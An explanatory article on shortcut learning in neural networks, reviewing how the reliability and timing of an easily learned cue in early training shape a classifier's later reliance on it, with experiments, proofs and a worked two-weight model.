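# How the timing and reliability of a shortcut cue in early training affect a neural network's later reliance on it

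## Shortcut cues and how reliance on them is measured

A shortcut cue is an easily learned feature of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably in use. A network that labels photographs of cows may depend on the grass around the animal and then fail on a cow at the beach. The animal is the core feature, the one that defines the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such failures shortcut learning. Its examples include a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

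Most research on shortcuts is about which cues a network learns. A narrower question is how a cue's reliability at different stages of training affects the network's later use of it. A network might keep using a cue that predicted the label almost perfectly early in training but no longer does. It might also make less use of a cue that was unreliable at first, even after the cue becomes reliable. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking, in which an animal that already links a light flash with food sometimes fails to link a new, equally predictive cue with food. For networks, most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and small controlled models, and it applies only indirectly to larger systems.

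### How a classifier picks up a cue

Suppose a network has to name handwritten digits in a dataset where each of the ten digits usually has its own texture. Most sevens have striped strokes, for example, and most threes have dotted ones. The shape of the strokes is the core feature, and the texture is the shortcut cue. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on digits of this kind in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*.

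A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this through layers of simple units, with adjustable weights that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of labelled images, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the labels. Backpropagation then computes whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and gradient descent updates each weight slightly in that direction, by an amount scaled by the learning rate. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 give 20 updates per epoch.

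Nothing in this training procedure favours shape over texture. If every seven has stripes, weights that respond to stripes lower the loss as much as weights that respond to the outline of a seven. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy dataset in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were in other positions, so it had learned location. It could also have classified the training images by shape, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

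The layers before the last one turn an image into a list of numbers, the network's representation of that image. The last layer, the final classifier, weighs those numbers to produce a score for each class. A representation can therefore contain the shape of a digit even when the final classifier gives nearly all its weight to the texture. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found something similar in images that combine landbirds and waterbirds with land and water backgrounds. When the background matched the bird in every training image, their network scored 38.4 percent on its worst combination of bird and background. On the same birds against plain grey, it scored 94 percent on the worse of the two bird types. They had first trained the network on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where it may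 have learned something about birds, but they report similar results on other datasets without this earlier training.

Researchers can manipulate a cue in the images used to train the whole network, or in those used to fit a new final classifier on the outputs of a frozen encoder, which is a trained network with fixed weights. The frozen-encoder experiment takes little compute and measures how easily a classifier can learn a texture rule from a given representation. It cannot show that early exposure to the cue shaped the representation, because the encoder's weights are fixed before the cue is introduced. Park and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment and drew separate conclusions from each.

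### Reliability in numbers

Let *y* be the true digit and *t* the digit to which the texture points. The reliability of the cue is the match probability

$$p = P(t = y),$$

the share of examples in which the texture points to the correct label. Park and colleagues call it cue precision. In the remaining examples they give the digit a texture that belongs to some other class. At *p* = 1 every seven has stripes. At *p* = 0.10, with ten digits, stripes turn up on sevens no more often than on anything else, and the cue is decorrelated: it is present in the data but matches the label only at chance. An absent cue, by contrast, does not appear at all in the data of a given training stage, as when all the digits have plain strokes. The two are easy to confuse and they affect training differently. A decorrelated texture makes a texture rule wrong on nine images in ten, so gradient descent works against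 that rule. Plain strokes exert no such direct pressure.

Mutual information, which Park and colleagues give alongside the match probability, converts *p* into bits. It measures how much the texture reduces uncertainty about the digit, and for *K* equally common classes it is

$$I = \log_2 K - \left[\,p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{K-1}{1-p}\,\right].$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the digit before anyone looks at the texture, which is 3.32 bits for ten digits. The bracket is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, when the digit that the texture indicates has probability *p* and the other *K* − 1 digits share the rest equally. At *p* = 0.50, the texture provides 3.32 − 0.50 − 2.08 = 0.74 bits of information about the digit.

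| Reliability *p* (ten classes) | Information about the digit |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.13 bits |
| 0.50 | 0.74 bits |
| 0.75 | 1.72 bits |
| 1.00 | 3.32 bits |

The cue's information rises very unevenly with *p*. Raising *p* from 0.75 to 1 adds 1.60 bits, almost half of the total and more than twice what raising it from 0.10 to 0.50 adds. A sharp jump in reliance near *p* = 1 therefore coincides with the largest change in the cue's information. Values of *p* also can't be compared directly between tasks with different numbers of classes, since *p* = 0.25 is chance with four classes but above chance with ten. Even at *p* = 0, the cue is more informative than at chance. If sevens never had stripes, stripes would rule out a seven, which is worth 0.15 bits with ten digits.

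A cue's reliability depends on both the cue and the labels, while its ease is how quickly gradient training picks it up, whatever its reliability. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) treat the two separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, calling them predictivity and availability. In one of their set-ups, each image contains a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape carries information about the label. Enlarging the circle makes its colour more available to the network without changing the colour's predictivity.

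### Four tests

Reliance is how far a network's answers change when an experimenter changes the cue and leaves the core feature alone. Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to it. Let *a* be the network's accuracy on images in which shape and texture agree, and *c* its accuracy on images in which they disagree. On test images with the same reliability as the training set,

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,c.$$

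A network that always follows texture still scores 95 percent at *p* = 0.95. At *p* = 1 the term with *c* vanishes, and adding more of these test images cannot help distinguish a texture rule from a shape rule. Park and colleagues fitted classifiers on frozen encoders at *p* = 1, and these averaged 98.7 percent accuracy on matched digits and 0.5 percent on conflicting ones.

Their protocol has four tests. The table gives the scores of two hypothetical networks, one that uses only shape and one that uses only texture, after training on ten digits at *p* = 1.

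| Test | Image | Shape-only network | Texture-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Shape and texture related as in training | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Conflict | Shape of one digit, texture of another | 100% correct | 0% correct, 100% cue choice |
| Cue suppressed | Shape with little or no texture | 100% correct | About 10% correct |
| Object suppressed | Texture with little or no shape | About 10% cue choice | 100% cue choice |

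The cue-choice rate is the share of conflict examples on which the network gives the label the cue points to. Park and colleagues, whose cue is always a texture, call it texture choice and also compute it on object-suppressed images. The cue-choice rate and accuracy can add up to less than 100 percent, because a network shown a striped three can also answer "eight", which matches neither the digit nor the cue. When both are low, the problem is a weak classifier rather than reliance on a shortcut.

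Combining the rates of shape and texture answers into one score is risky because it can hide how often a model gives either answer. Research on shape and texture usually divides the number of shape answers by the total number of shape and texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8 percent shape answers and 2 percent texture answers gets the same score as a model with 80 and 20 percent. They also object to limiting the permitted answers to a handful of classes. On the standard benchmark of photographs with conflicting shape and texture, convolutional networks (the classic design for images) named the shape's class 4 percent of the time and the texture's class 21 percent of the time when they could choose from all labels. With the restricted list, the rates were much more even, at 20 and 30 percent.

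Conflict and suppression tests have also disagreed on natural photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a network may follow a cue in a conflict merely because the cue is conspicuous. They instead suppressed each feature and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard convolutional network kept 80 percent of its accuracy after they smoothed the texture, but only 28 percent after they shuffled small patches of the image to break up local shape. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. This comparison is weak because the two treatments may not have been equally strong. By their own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture in place. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, compared treatments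 that they estimated would reduce the differences between categories by similar amounts. All five of their convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurred texture than from distorted shape. They had also replaced patch shuffling with a smoother distortion, so the reversal does not come only from matching the strength of the treatments.

Textured digits avoid much of this problem because the experimenter added the texture and can leave it out. Removing the object is harder. For photographs, Park and colleagues blurred the picture, lowered its resolution and contrast, and mixed 10 percent of the result with 90 percent texture, which they describe as an approximate test. Even removing the shape completely has a limit, because a network that must give some answer may well classify a shapeless patch of stripes as a seven, yet still rely on shape over texture whenever a shape is present.

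Some reliance on the cue can be sensible. If the strokes are smudged and the texture indicates the correct digit three times in four, the best possible classifier would use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore compute how much a statistically optimal classifier would rely on the cue, given the same data, and subtract that from the network's reliance. The correction hardly matters for clean digits, because their shape alone identifies them.

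### Two stages of training

To study timing, experimenters split training into an early and a later stage and change the cue's reliability between them. When the later stage continues training an already trained network on new data, it is usually called fine-tuning.

The stages can come in several orders, and a result from one order is weak evidence about the others. In the reliable-then-decorrelated order, training starts at *p* = 1 and continues at *p* = 0.10, so any reliance left at the end has persisted despite direct correction. In the reliable-then-absent order, the later digits all have plain strokes. Later training therefore never directly penalises the texture rule, and the experimenter has to bring the textures back in a conflict test to check whether the network still uses it. The unreliable-then-reliable order starts at *p* = 0.10, which gives the network time to learn shape,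 and then makes the texture a perfect predictor. This order tests whether the early stage prevents, or at least slows, the uptake of the cue.

This layout comes from research on critical periods, which are early windows when a temporary disturbance has a lasting effect that it would not have later. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes networks trained first on images with a cataract-like defect and then on normal ones, and plots final accuracy against the epoch at which the defect ended. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with 160 epochs of clean images after the defective ones, and compared the result with a network trained on clean images for the same total time.

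Testing how early training affects later reliance on texture requires two networks with different early stages and the same later stage. If a network trained at *p* = 1 and then at *p* = 0.10 relies on texture less than one trained at *p* = 1 throughout, the difference reflects the later data, and the most recent data usually dominate a network's behaviour. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) started pairs of networks from identical weights and trained one on task A and then B, and the other on B and then A. Both then trained on a common final task C, with the same batches in the same order and for the same number of steps. For the textured digits, the equivalent is a pair in which one network starts at *p* = 1 and the other at *p* = 0.10, and both then train on the same batches. Small disturbances can also make two runs diverge, so a single pair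 is weak evidence; Mutlu's main experiment used 20.

*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) lists what carries over from one training stage to the next besides the weights, including momentum, a running average of past gradients that many training methods add to each step. Its half-life is log 0.5 / log β steps, where β is the share of the average that each step keeps. At the common setting of β = 0.9, the half-life is between six and seven steps, so momentum alone cannot explain an effect that persists for epochs. Mutlu reset it before the common stage anyway. The learning rate is a more plausible explanation. It often shrinks during training, and a network that enters the later stage with a small learning rate may keep an old rule only because its weights can no longer move far. In Pawlak's experiments, returning the learning rate to its initial value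 after the defective images almost closed the gap with clean training.

The result of a conflict test also depends on how long the later stage has run. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) reports that, within a few hundred updates, a short probe of the network's response no longer showed any trace of an intervention. A conflict test just after the switch can therefore show a strong effect of history where a later test shows none. Park and colleagues tested their photograph classifiers at seven points, from 0 to 48 epochs into the later stage.

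## Why easy cues are learned first

A network learns some features faster than others, so early and late training differ even when a cue's reliability stays constant. If the textures on the digits are easier to learn than the shapes, the network spends its first epochs learning the texture shortcut. Experiments that change a cue's reliability partway through training therefore intervene in a process that already favours easy cues.

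### Experiments with an easy and a hard feature

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, made small black-and-white images in three classes, with two features that were each enough to identify the class. The easy feature was a scatter of pixels, which was spread evenly, bunched in the centre or pushed into the corners, depending on the class. The hard feature was a code of three small symbols at random positions, such as two plus signs and a cross. Networks took about 95 epochs to converge when trained on only the scatter and about 849 when trained on only the symbols. Networks trained on both features scored 96.2 percent on the scatter alone but 33.3 percent on the symbols alone, which is chance for three classes.

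Wolnitza and Dellen then gave 23 percent of the training images a scatter from the wrong class, which lowered the scatter's reliability from 1 to 0.77. Accuracy on the symbols alone rose to 85.0 percent, and accuracy on the scatter alone fell to 77.4 percent. They suggest that when both features are perfectly reliable, two equally good solutions exist, and training ends at the one it can reach in fewer steps. In their account, wrong-class scatters make the easy solution worse, so training continues past it. They did not test this explanation directly. The wrong-class scatters were also present throughout training, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of early ones from that of late ones.

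Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, coloured handwritten digits so that 99 percent of the training images had the usual colour for their digit. They trained one network to name the digit, with colour as the misleading cue, and another to name the colour, with the digit as the misleading cue. They did the same with photographs of objects, where each kind of object usually had its own type of image distortion. The table gives accuracy on test images in which the two features are unrelated.

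| Task | Misleading cue | Trained with the correlation | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Name the colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Name the object | Distortion | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Name the distortion | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The correlation between digit and colour is the same in both directions, so reliability cannot explain the difference. Colour harms digit learning because colour is easier to learn. The digit network still did not rely entirely on colour. A network that used only colour would have scored 10 percent on this test, and this network named the right digit in 44.8 percent of the conflicting images alone.

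The training curves show the order of learning. When colour was the misleading cue, the loss on images with the usual colour fell quickly to almost zero. The loss on images with a conflicting colour rose at first and began to fall only after that. When the digit was the misleading cue, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023) used prediction depth to measure how easy a cue is to learn. Prediction depth is the number of layers a network needs to classify an image. At each layer, they predicted the image's class from the images with the most similar representations. The prediction depth is the first layer after which this prediction no longer changes. They then trained a network on images made of two stacked pictures, with the core feature in the bottom half and a perfectly reliable cue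 in the top half, and tested it with the top half blacked out.

When the core feature was a coat or a dress in the lower picture (mean depth 3.9), accuracy was 99.0 percent with a harder cue, an aeroplane or a car (6.8). With an easier cue, a handwritten 0 or 1 (2.2), it fell to 50.8 percent, about chance. Five of the six pairings fitted this pattern closely. In the sixth, the cue was a simple white patch and the core feature was a 0 or 1, and accuracy averaged 68.8 percent but varied widely between runs. An easier cue therefore does not always stop a network from using a core feature that is itself easy.

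Prediction depth can also reveal a shortcut early in training. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, where many patients already had a chest drain as treatment. After one epoch, there were already clusters of images with prediction depths around layers 4 and 40. These clusters stayed almost constant while another at layer 88 kept growing. Heat maps showed that the first layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks. The finished network scored 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.74 for those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A low prediction depth shows only that the network has found an easy solution, so someone who knows the task has to judge whether an easy solution is plausible.

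Language models can show a similar preference. In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a LessWrong post, researchers fine-tuned a language model to separate Spanish code from English prose. When given English code and Spanish prose, the model sorted them by language. This shows which feature the model ended up using, but not which it learned first.

### A proof for one cue and one core feature

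LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved the order of learning for a small network on artificial data. Each example is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1, which mathematicians picture as a corner of a *d*-dimensional cube (the Boolean hypercube). The label depends on the first two numbers:

$$y = -x_1x_2.$$

The label is +1 when the first two numbers in the input differ and −1 when they are equal. This rule, known as exclusive or (XOR), is the core feature. The third number, *x*₃, is the shortcut cue and equals the label with probability *p*. The other numbers are random noise.

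XOR is hard to learn because neither *x*₁ nor *x*₂ carries any information about the label by itself. The cue requires reading a single number. The network has one hidden layer of *N* units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x),$$

and the sign of *f* is its answer. Training adjusts both the input weights *w* and the output weights *a*, using fresh examples in every batch. Two units can express the cue, since max(0, *x*₃) − max(0, −*x*₃) = *x*₃. XOR takes four, which together compute ½(|*x*₁ − *x*₂| − |*x*₁ + *x*₂|).

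At the start all weights are small and random, so the output is close to zero and every example contributes equally to the gradient. One step with learning rate η then changes a unit's weight on the cue by about

$$\Delta w_3 \approx \eta\, a\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

A cue that is more reliable than chance therefore has an immediate effect. The change in the weight on *x*₁ depends on the average of *y* times *x*₁. This product equals −*x*₂, which averages to zero over the data. Over the inputs that activate the unit, the average differs from zero only because the unit happens to have a small weight on *x*₂. That weight is typically about 1/√*d* of the length of the weight vector, so the first push towards XOR is weaker than the push towards the cue by a factor of roughly √*d*, or about ten with 100 inputs.

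The proof follows the weights through three phases. In a very short first phase, each unit's weight on the cue takes the same sign as its output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the cue's weight grows exponentially until the network follows the cue on almost every example. The weights for XOR also grow exponentially at a similar rate, and at this point they lag only because their initial push was much weaker.

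The third phase takes up most of training. Let *γ* be the strength of the network's cue-based output and *ψ*(*γ*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*γ*)) the probability that it assigns to the label the cue points to. The cue's weight now changes by

$$\Delta w_3 \approx \eta\, w_3\,\bigl(p - \psi(\gamma)\bigr),$$

so its growth slows as the network's confidence in the cue approaches the cue's actual reliability. Meanwhile, the upper bound on the growth of the XOR weights shrinks roughly in proportion to *e*^(−*γ*). The network already classifies most examples confidently, and they produce little gradient from which it could learn the core feature.

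The theorem applies to a cue that becomes almost perfect as the number of inputs *d* grows, with 1 − *p* shrinking faster than 1/log *d*. After about log(*d*)/η steps, up to small factors, accuracy is almost 100 percent on matched examples and almost zero on conflicting ones. With two classes, this means a cue-choice rate of nearly 100 percent. Without a cue, the same kind of network learns XOR in about that many steps, as Glasgow had shown in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2024). The theorem does not show that the network would still ignore XOR after much longer training.

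For less reliable cues, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation rather than a full proof. In a simulated run with 100 inputs and *p* = 0.9, the cue dominated and the XOR weights stayed small. When they lowered the reliability further, several units learned XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both matched and conflicting examples correctly. The cue's weights rose and then fell, but not to zero.

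Their calculation for a single unit gives the time at which XOR overtakes the cue:

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/c_0\right)}{2p(1-p)\,\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where *c*₀ is the unit's initial XOR weight and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For *c*₀ = 0.01, the formula gives about 13 at *p* = 0.9, 59 at *p* = 0.99 and 404 at *p* = 0.999. Between a cue that fails once in ten examples and one that fails once in a thousand, the wait grows about thirtyfold. A training run of fixed length could thus end before the crossing for one cue and after it for the other.

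The proof covers two-layer networks, binary inputs and a single cue. It also assumes an unlimited supply of new examples, whereas most image classifiers train on the same examples many times.

### How ease and reliability change the speed of core learning

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) separately varied how easy the cue was to learn and how reliable it was. Their features were mostly parities, which are products of several inputs, each +1 or −1. XOR is a parity of two inputs, up to its sign. Longer parities are harder to learn because no smaller group of the inputs helps predict the product. In a typical run, the cue was a parity of four inputs and the core feature a parity of ten. They counted the epochs until the network's answers followed the core feature almost perfectly.

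Simpler cues delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a cue nearly as complex as the core feature caused a noticeable delay. Cue reliability had little effect up to about *p* = 0.8, after which the number of epochs needed to learn the core feature rose steeply. Given unlimited fresh data, the network still learned the core feature completely at *p* = 0.99. With a fixed training set, the delay worsened final performance.

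Their formulas for the first gradients show how large the cue's lead is. If the cue has *s* inputs, the core feature *c* inputs and the whole example *n* inputs, the push towards the cue exceeds the push towards the core feature by a factor of the order of

$$(2p - 1)\, n^{(c-s)/2}.$$

Each extra input in the core feature thus shrinks the feature's gradient by a factor of about √*n*, comparable to the gap between the cue and XOR in the theorem. When the core feature is much more complex than the cue, the cue has the stronger gradient even if its reliability is only slightly above chance.

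A second calculation shows how much core learning slows once the network has fitted the cue. If the cue matches the label in a fraction *p* of examples, the best the network can do from the cue alone is to give probability *p* to the label the cue indicates. Its error is then 1 − *p* on matched examples and *p* on conflicting ones, which averages to 2*p*(1 − *p*), compared with ½ for a network that has learned nothing. The gradient towards the core feature shrinks in the same proportion, to 4*p*(1 − *p*) of its original size.

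| Reliability *p* (two classes) | Core gradient compared with no correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 4% |

The factor changes slowly at first and then drops sharply near *p* = 1, much as the measured delays change slowly and then rise steeply. It relies on Qiu and colleagues' simplifying assumption that one part of the network has learned the cue while the rest is still close to zero. They suggest that the delays also rise steeply because it is hard for training to undo units that have specialised in a very reliable cue.

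Pretraining and high learning rates can also weaken the advantage of easy cues. In the same experiments, image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet were much less sensitive to the cue's ease and reliability than classifiers trained from random weights. Barsbey (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks trained with high learning rates were more likely to use the core feature, for instance in images that contained a bright digit and a dim one. An experiment on early reliability that uses a pretrained network or an unusually high learning rate may therefore find weaker reliance on the cue for reasons unrelated to timing.

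### Using early learning to find shortcuts

If networks learn shortcuts first, the examples a network gets wrong early in training should mostly be those where the cue points to the wrong label. Several debiasing methods depend on this idea. They are attractive because nobody has to label the cue or even know what it is.

Nam and colleagues named their method, like their paper, Learning from Failure. It trains two networks side by side. The first uses a modified loss that gives more weight to examples on which the network already assigns a high probability to the correct label, so it becomes more and more committed to whatever it learned early. The second network gives each example the weight

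$$W = \frac{L_B}{L_B + L_D},$$

where *L*_B is the biased network's loss on that example and *L*_D the second network's own. An example that only the biased network finds difficult gets a weight close to 1. On the coloured digits with 99.5 percent reliability, this raised accuracy on test images with unrelated colours from 35.3 to 63.4 percent. At 95 percent reliability, where ordinary training did better to begin with, it rose from 77.6 to 85.4 percent.

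Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, gave the idea a mathematical basis. They analysed a two-layer network in the first steps of training, when it behaves almost like a linear model. With two equally common classes and a cue of reliability *p*, their result implies that the cue contributes more to the output than the core feature does when

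$$(2p-1)\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2 > \lVert v_c\rVert^2,$$

where ‖*v*_s‖ and ‖*v*_c‖ are the magnitudes of the cue and the core feature in the input. At *p* = 0.9, the cue's squared magnitude has to be at least a quarter larger than that of the core feature. A large, conspicuous cue can therefore lead even if it is wrong fairly often.

As the cue's contribution grows, the network's outputs become more different between examples of the same class where the cue matches the class and those where it conflicts. The SPARE method clusters the examples of each class by this output within the first few epochs, then trains with a sampling scheme that draws more often from the small clusters. On digits where each class had a usual colour, colour almost entirely determined the output of a small convolutional network up to the second epoch, and the groups were easy to separate.

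Qiu and colleagues tested SPARE and Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the examples an early network misclassifies. Both methods identified the conflicting examples well when the cue was much easier to learn than the core feature, as it is in most standard benchmarks. To test cues closer in difficulty to the core feature, the researchers used staircase functions, which combine short products of inputs with progressively longer ones. A network learns the short products first and builds on them, so it makes progress on the cue and the core feature at the same time. They also made a harder domino dataset, with cats and dogs as the core feature and trucks and cars as the cue.

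They scored each method by the number of examples shared between the set it picked out and the set that truly conflicted, divided by the number of examples in either set. A perfect match would score 1. On the two hard datasets, every method scored below 0.5 at every epoch. Retraining with extra weight on the selected examples did not help either. The group with the lowest accuracy reached 42 percent for the staircase and 53 percent for the dominoes, where guessing gives 50 percent.

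These datasets were built to be difficult for such methods, but the overlap was also poor on the real-world datasets they tried. Some of those have ambiguous labels and cues that are hard to separate from the core features, so they are weaker evidence about the order of learning. Timing can cause trouble even with a very easy cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that Just Train Twice has to wait until the network has learned the cue, because before that its mistakes are little help in identifying which examples conflict.

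### Preferences that change during training

A network's preference can also reverse while the data stay the same. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues worked out the full course of training for a linear classifier in *Bias in Motion* (2024). In one case, the data form two clouds of points. The core feature is a direction that determines every label, and the cue is the cloud a point belongs to, which predicts the label 90 percent of the time.

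The classifier learns the two directions on different timescales:

$$\tau_{\text{cue}} = \frac{1}{\eta(v+\Delta)}, \qquad \tau_{\text{core}} = \frac{1}{\eta\Delta}.$$

Here *v* measures how far apart the clouds are, and Δ measures how widely the points spread within each cloud. In the paper's example, *v* is 16 and Δ is 0.1, so the cue's timescale is 161 times shorter. The classifier first aligned almost perfectly with the cue, then shifted until it aligned almost perfectly with the core feature. A linear model with this loss has no separate solutions in which training could get stuck, so its early preference for the cue delays the final rule without changing it. This model therefore can't account for lasting effects of early training.

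Jain and colleagues also found that the group of examples a classifier performs better on can change during training. They gave two groups slightly different labelling rules, so that no single linear classifier could fit both. At first, the classifier improved faster on the group whose inputs varied more. Later, the relative size of the groups mattered more, and the classifier could end up performing better on a large group with less variation. They observed similar shifts in deeper networks, including on real photographs. A debiasing method that identifies the worse-off group early in training could therefore give extra weight to the group that the classifier would have ended up performing better on anyway.

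## A small model of how early history affects later reliance

The linear classifier that Jain and colleagues analysed always lost its early preference for the cue because its training data allowed only one solution. Early training can permanently affect an equally simple model if the later data allow several solutions. A model with two weights shows when this happens. The numbers in the example are calculated rather than measured in an experiment.

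### Two features and one shared error

Suppose a model sorts images into two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. For each image it receives two numbers, a core feature and a cue. The core feature always equals *y*. The cue equals 3*y* when it matches the label and −3*y* when it conflicts. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results.

Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the contributions of the cue and the core feature to the output on a matched example, both measured towards the correct label. The output is then *c*₁ + *c*₂ on a matched example and *c*₂ − *c*₁ on a conflicting one, and the target is 1. If the output on a conflicting example is negative, the model has predicted the label indicated by the cue.

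Training reduces the squared difference between output and target. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its input and to the remaining error, which on matched examples is *e* = 1 − *c*₁ − *c*₂. The cue's weight grows three times as fast as the core feature's, and each unit of that weight also adds three times as much to the output. The cue's contribution therefore grows nine times as fast:

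$$\frac{dc_1}{dt} = 9e, \qquad \frac{dc_2}{dt} = e,$$

where time *t* is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If the cue is fully reliable from the start, both contributions begin at zero and split the error 9 to 1. Learning stops at *c*₁ = 0.9 and *c*₂ = 0.1. The core feature predicts every label and could have solved the task alone, but no error remains from which the model could learn more about it.

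The table shows where the model ends up when the early and later stages differ.

| Early stage | Later stage | Cue *c*₁ | Core *c*₂ | Output on a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue reliable | Cue reliable | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Cue reliable | Cue decorrelated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cue reliable | Cue absent | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Core fully learned (*c*₂ = 1) | Cue reliable | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Core partly learned (*c*₂ = 0.3) | Cue reliable | 0.63 | 0.37 | −0.26 |

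### After a reliable cue

With two classes, a decorrelated cue conflicts with the label on half of the examples. Averaged over matched and conflicting examples, the equations become

$$\frac{dc_1}{dt} = -9c_1, \qquad \frac{dc_2}{dt} = 1 - c_2.$$

The cue's large input made it easy to learn, but now makes its errors large too, so its contribution shrinks quickly. At about *t* = 0.15, when both contributions are near 0.23, the core feature starts to outweigh the cue if the two conflict. Direct correction thus reverses the model's answers in less time than the model took to learn the cue in the early stage, when it needed until *t* = 0.23 to remove 90 percent of its error.

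The two equations no longer share an error term. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) shows that in any one-layer linear model with uncorrelated inputs and squared loss, the gradient for one input does not depend on the weights of the others, so features in such a model compete only while they are correlated.

The cue's contribution shrinks more slowly if the cue is still somewhat reliable in the later stage. At any *p* below 1, some examples conflict, and only *c*₁ = 0 with *c*₂ = 1 fits them all. The timescale is roughly 1/(3.6*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 3 at *p* = 0.9, 28 at *p* = 0.99 and 278 at *p* = 0.999. As in the XOR network, training may end before the core feature replaces the cue.

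If the cue is absent instead, its input is zero, so its weight receives no gradient and *c*₁ stays at 0.9 while *c*₂ rises to 1. When the cue returns in a conflict test, the output is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the model barely gives the correct label. It starts to do so only after *t* = 2.2, about fourteen times as long as with a decorrelated cue.

The model answers correctly but still relies strongly on the cue. Switching the cue from matching to conflicting moves the output from 1.9 to 0.1, a change of 1.8. Before the later stage, the same switch moved it from 1 to −0.8, also a change of 1.8. The later stage taught the model the core feature without reducing the cue's influence. If a digit with a conflicting cue were smudged so that its shape gave 80 percent of the usual signal, the output would be 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the model would again choose the cue's label. A model could therefore have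 a cue-choice rate of zero on clean images and still depend heavily on the cue.

### Before a reliable cue

In the reverse order, the model learns the core feature before the cue becomes reliable. If *c*₂ has reached 1 by then, the error is zero and the cue gains nothing. If *c*₂ has reached only 0.3, the remaining 0.7 splits 9 to 1, so the cue gains 0.63 and the core feature gains 0.07. When the two conflict, the model follows the cue, because 0.63 exceeds the core feature's total of 0.37.

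The break-even point is the value of *c*₂ at which the final contributions are equal:

$$0.9(1 - c_2) = c_2 + 0.1(1 - c_2), \qquad c_2 = \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

A more conspicuous cue raises the threshold only slightly. The threshold is 0.495 when the cue is ten times larger than the core feature, and it can never exceed one half, because a core feature that supplies more than half of the output leaves less than half for the cue. Protection therefore depends on how much of the core feature the model has learned by the time of the switch. Park and colleagues found that a single epoch with a reliable cue removed most of the early benefit in photograph classifiers that had named the object on only 30.5 percent of conflict images before the switch.

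In this model, decorrelating the cue early in training gives the same result as leaving it out, because the cue's weight starts at zero and neither approach changes it on average. Any difference between the two in a real network must come from something the two-weight model lacks.

Psychologists explain blocking in animals with similar arithmetic. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, all the cues present on a trial share one prediction error, so an animal that already expects food has little error left for learning about a new cue. *PALMS* (2026), a software package for such models, reproduces this effect in simulations, where blocking also appears weaker when the new cue is more salient. A larger cue likewise weakens blocking in the two-weight example. With *c*₂ = 0.3 at the switch, a cue no larger than the core feature would gain a weight of only 0.35, and the model would follow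 the core feature when the two disagree.

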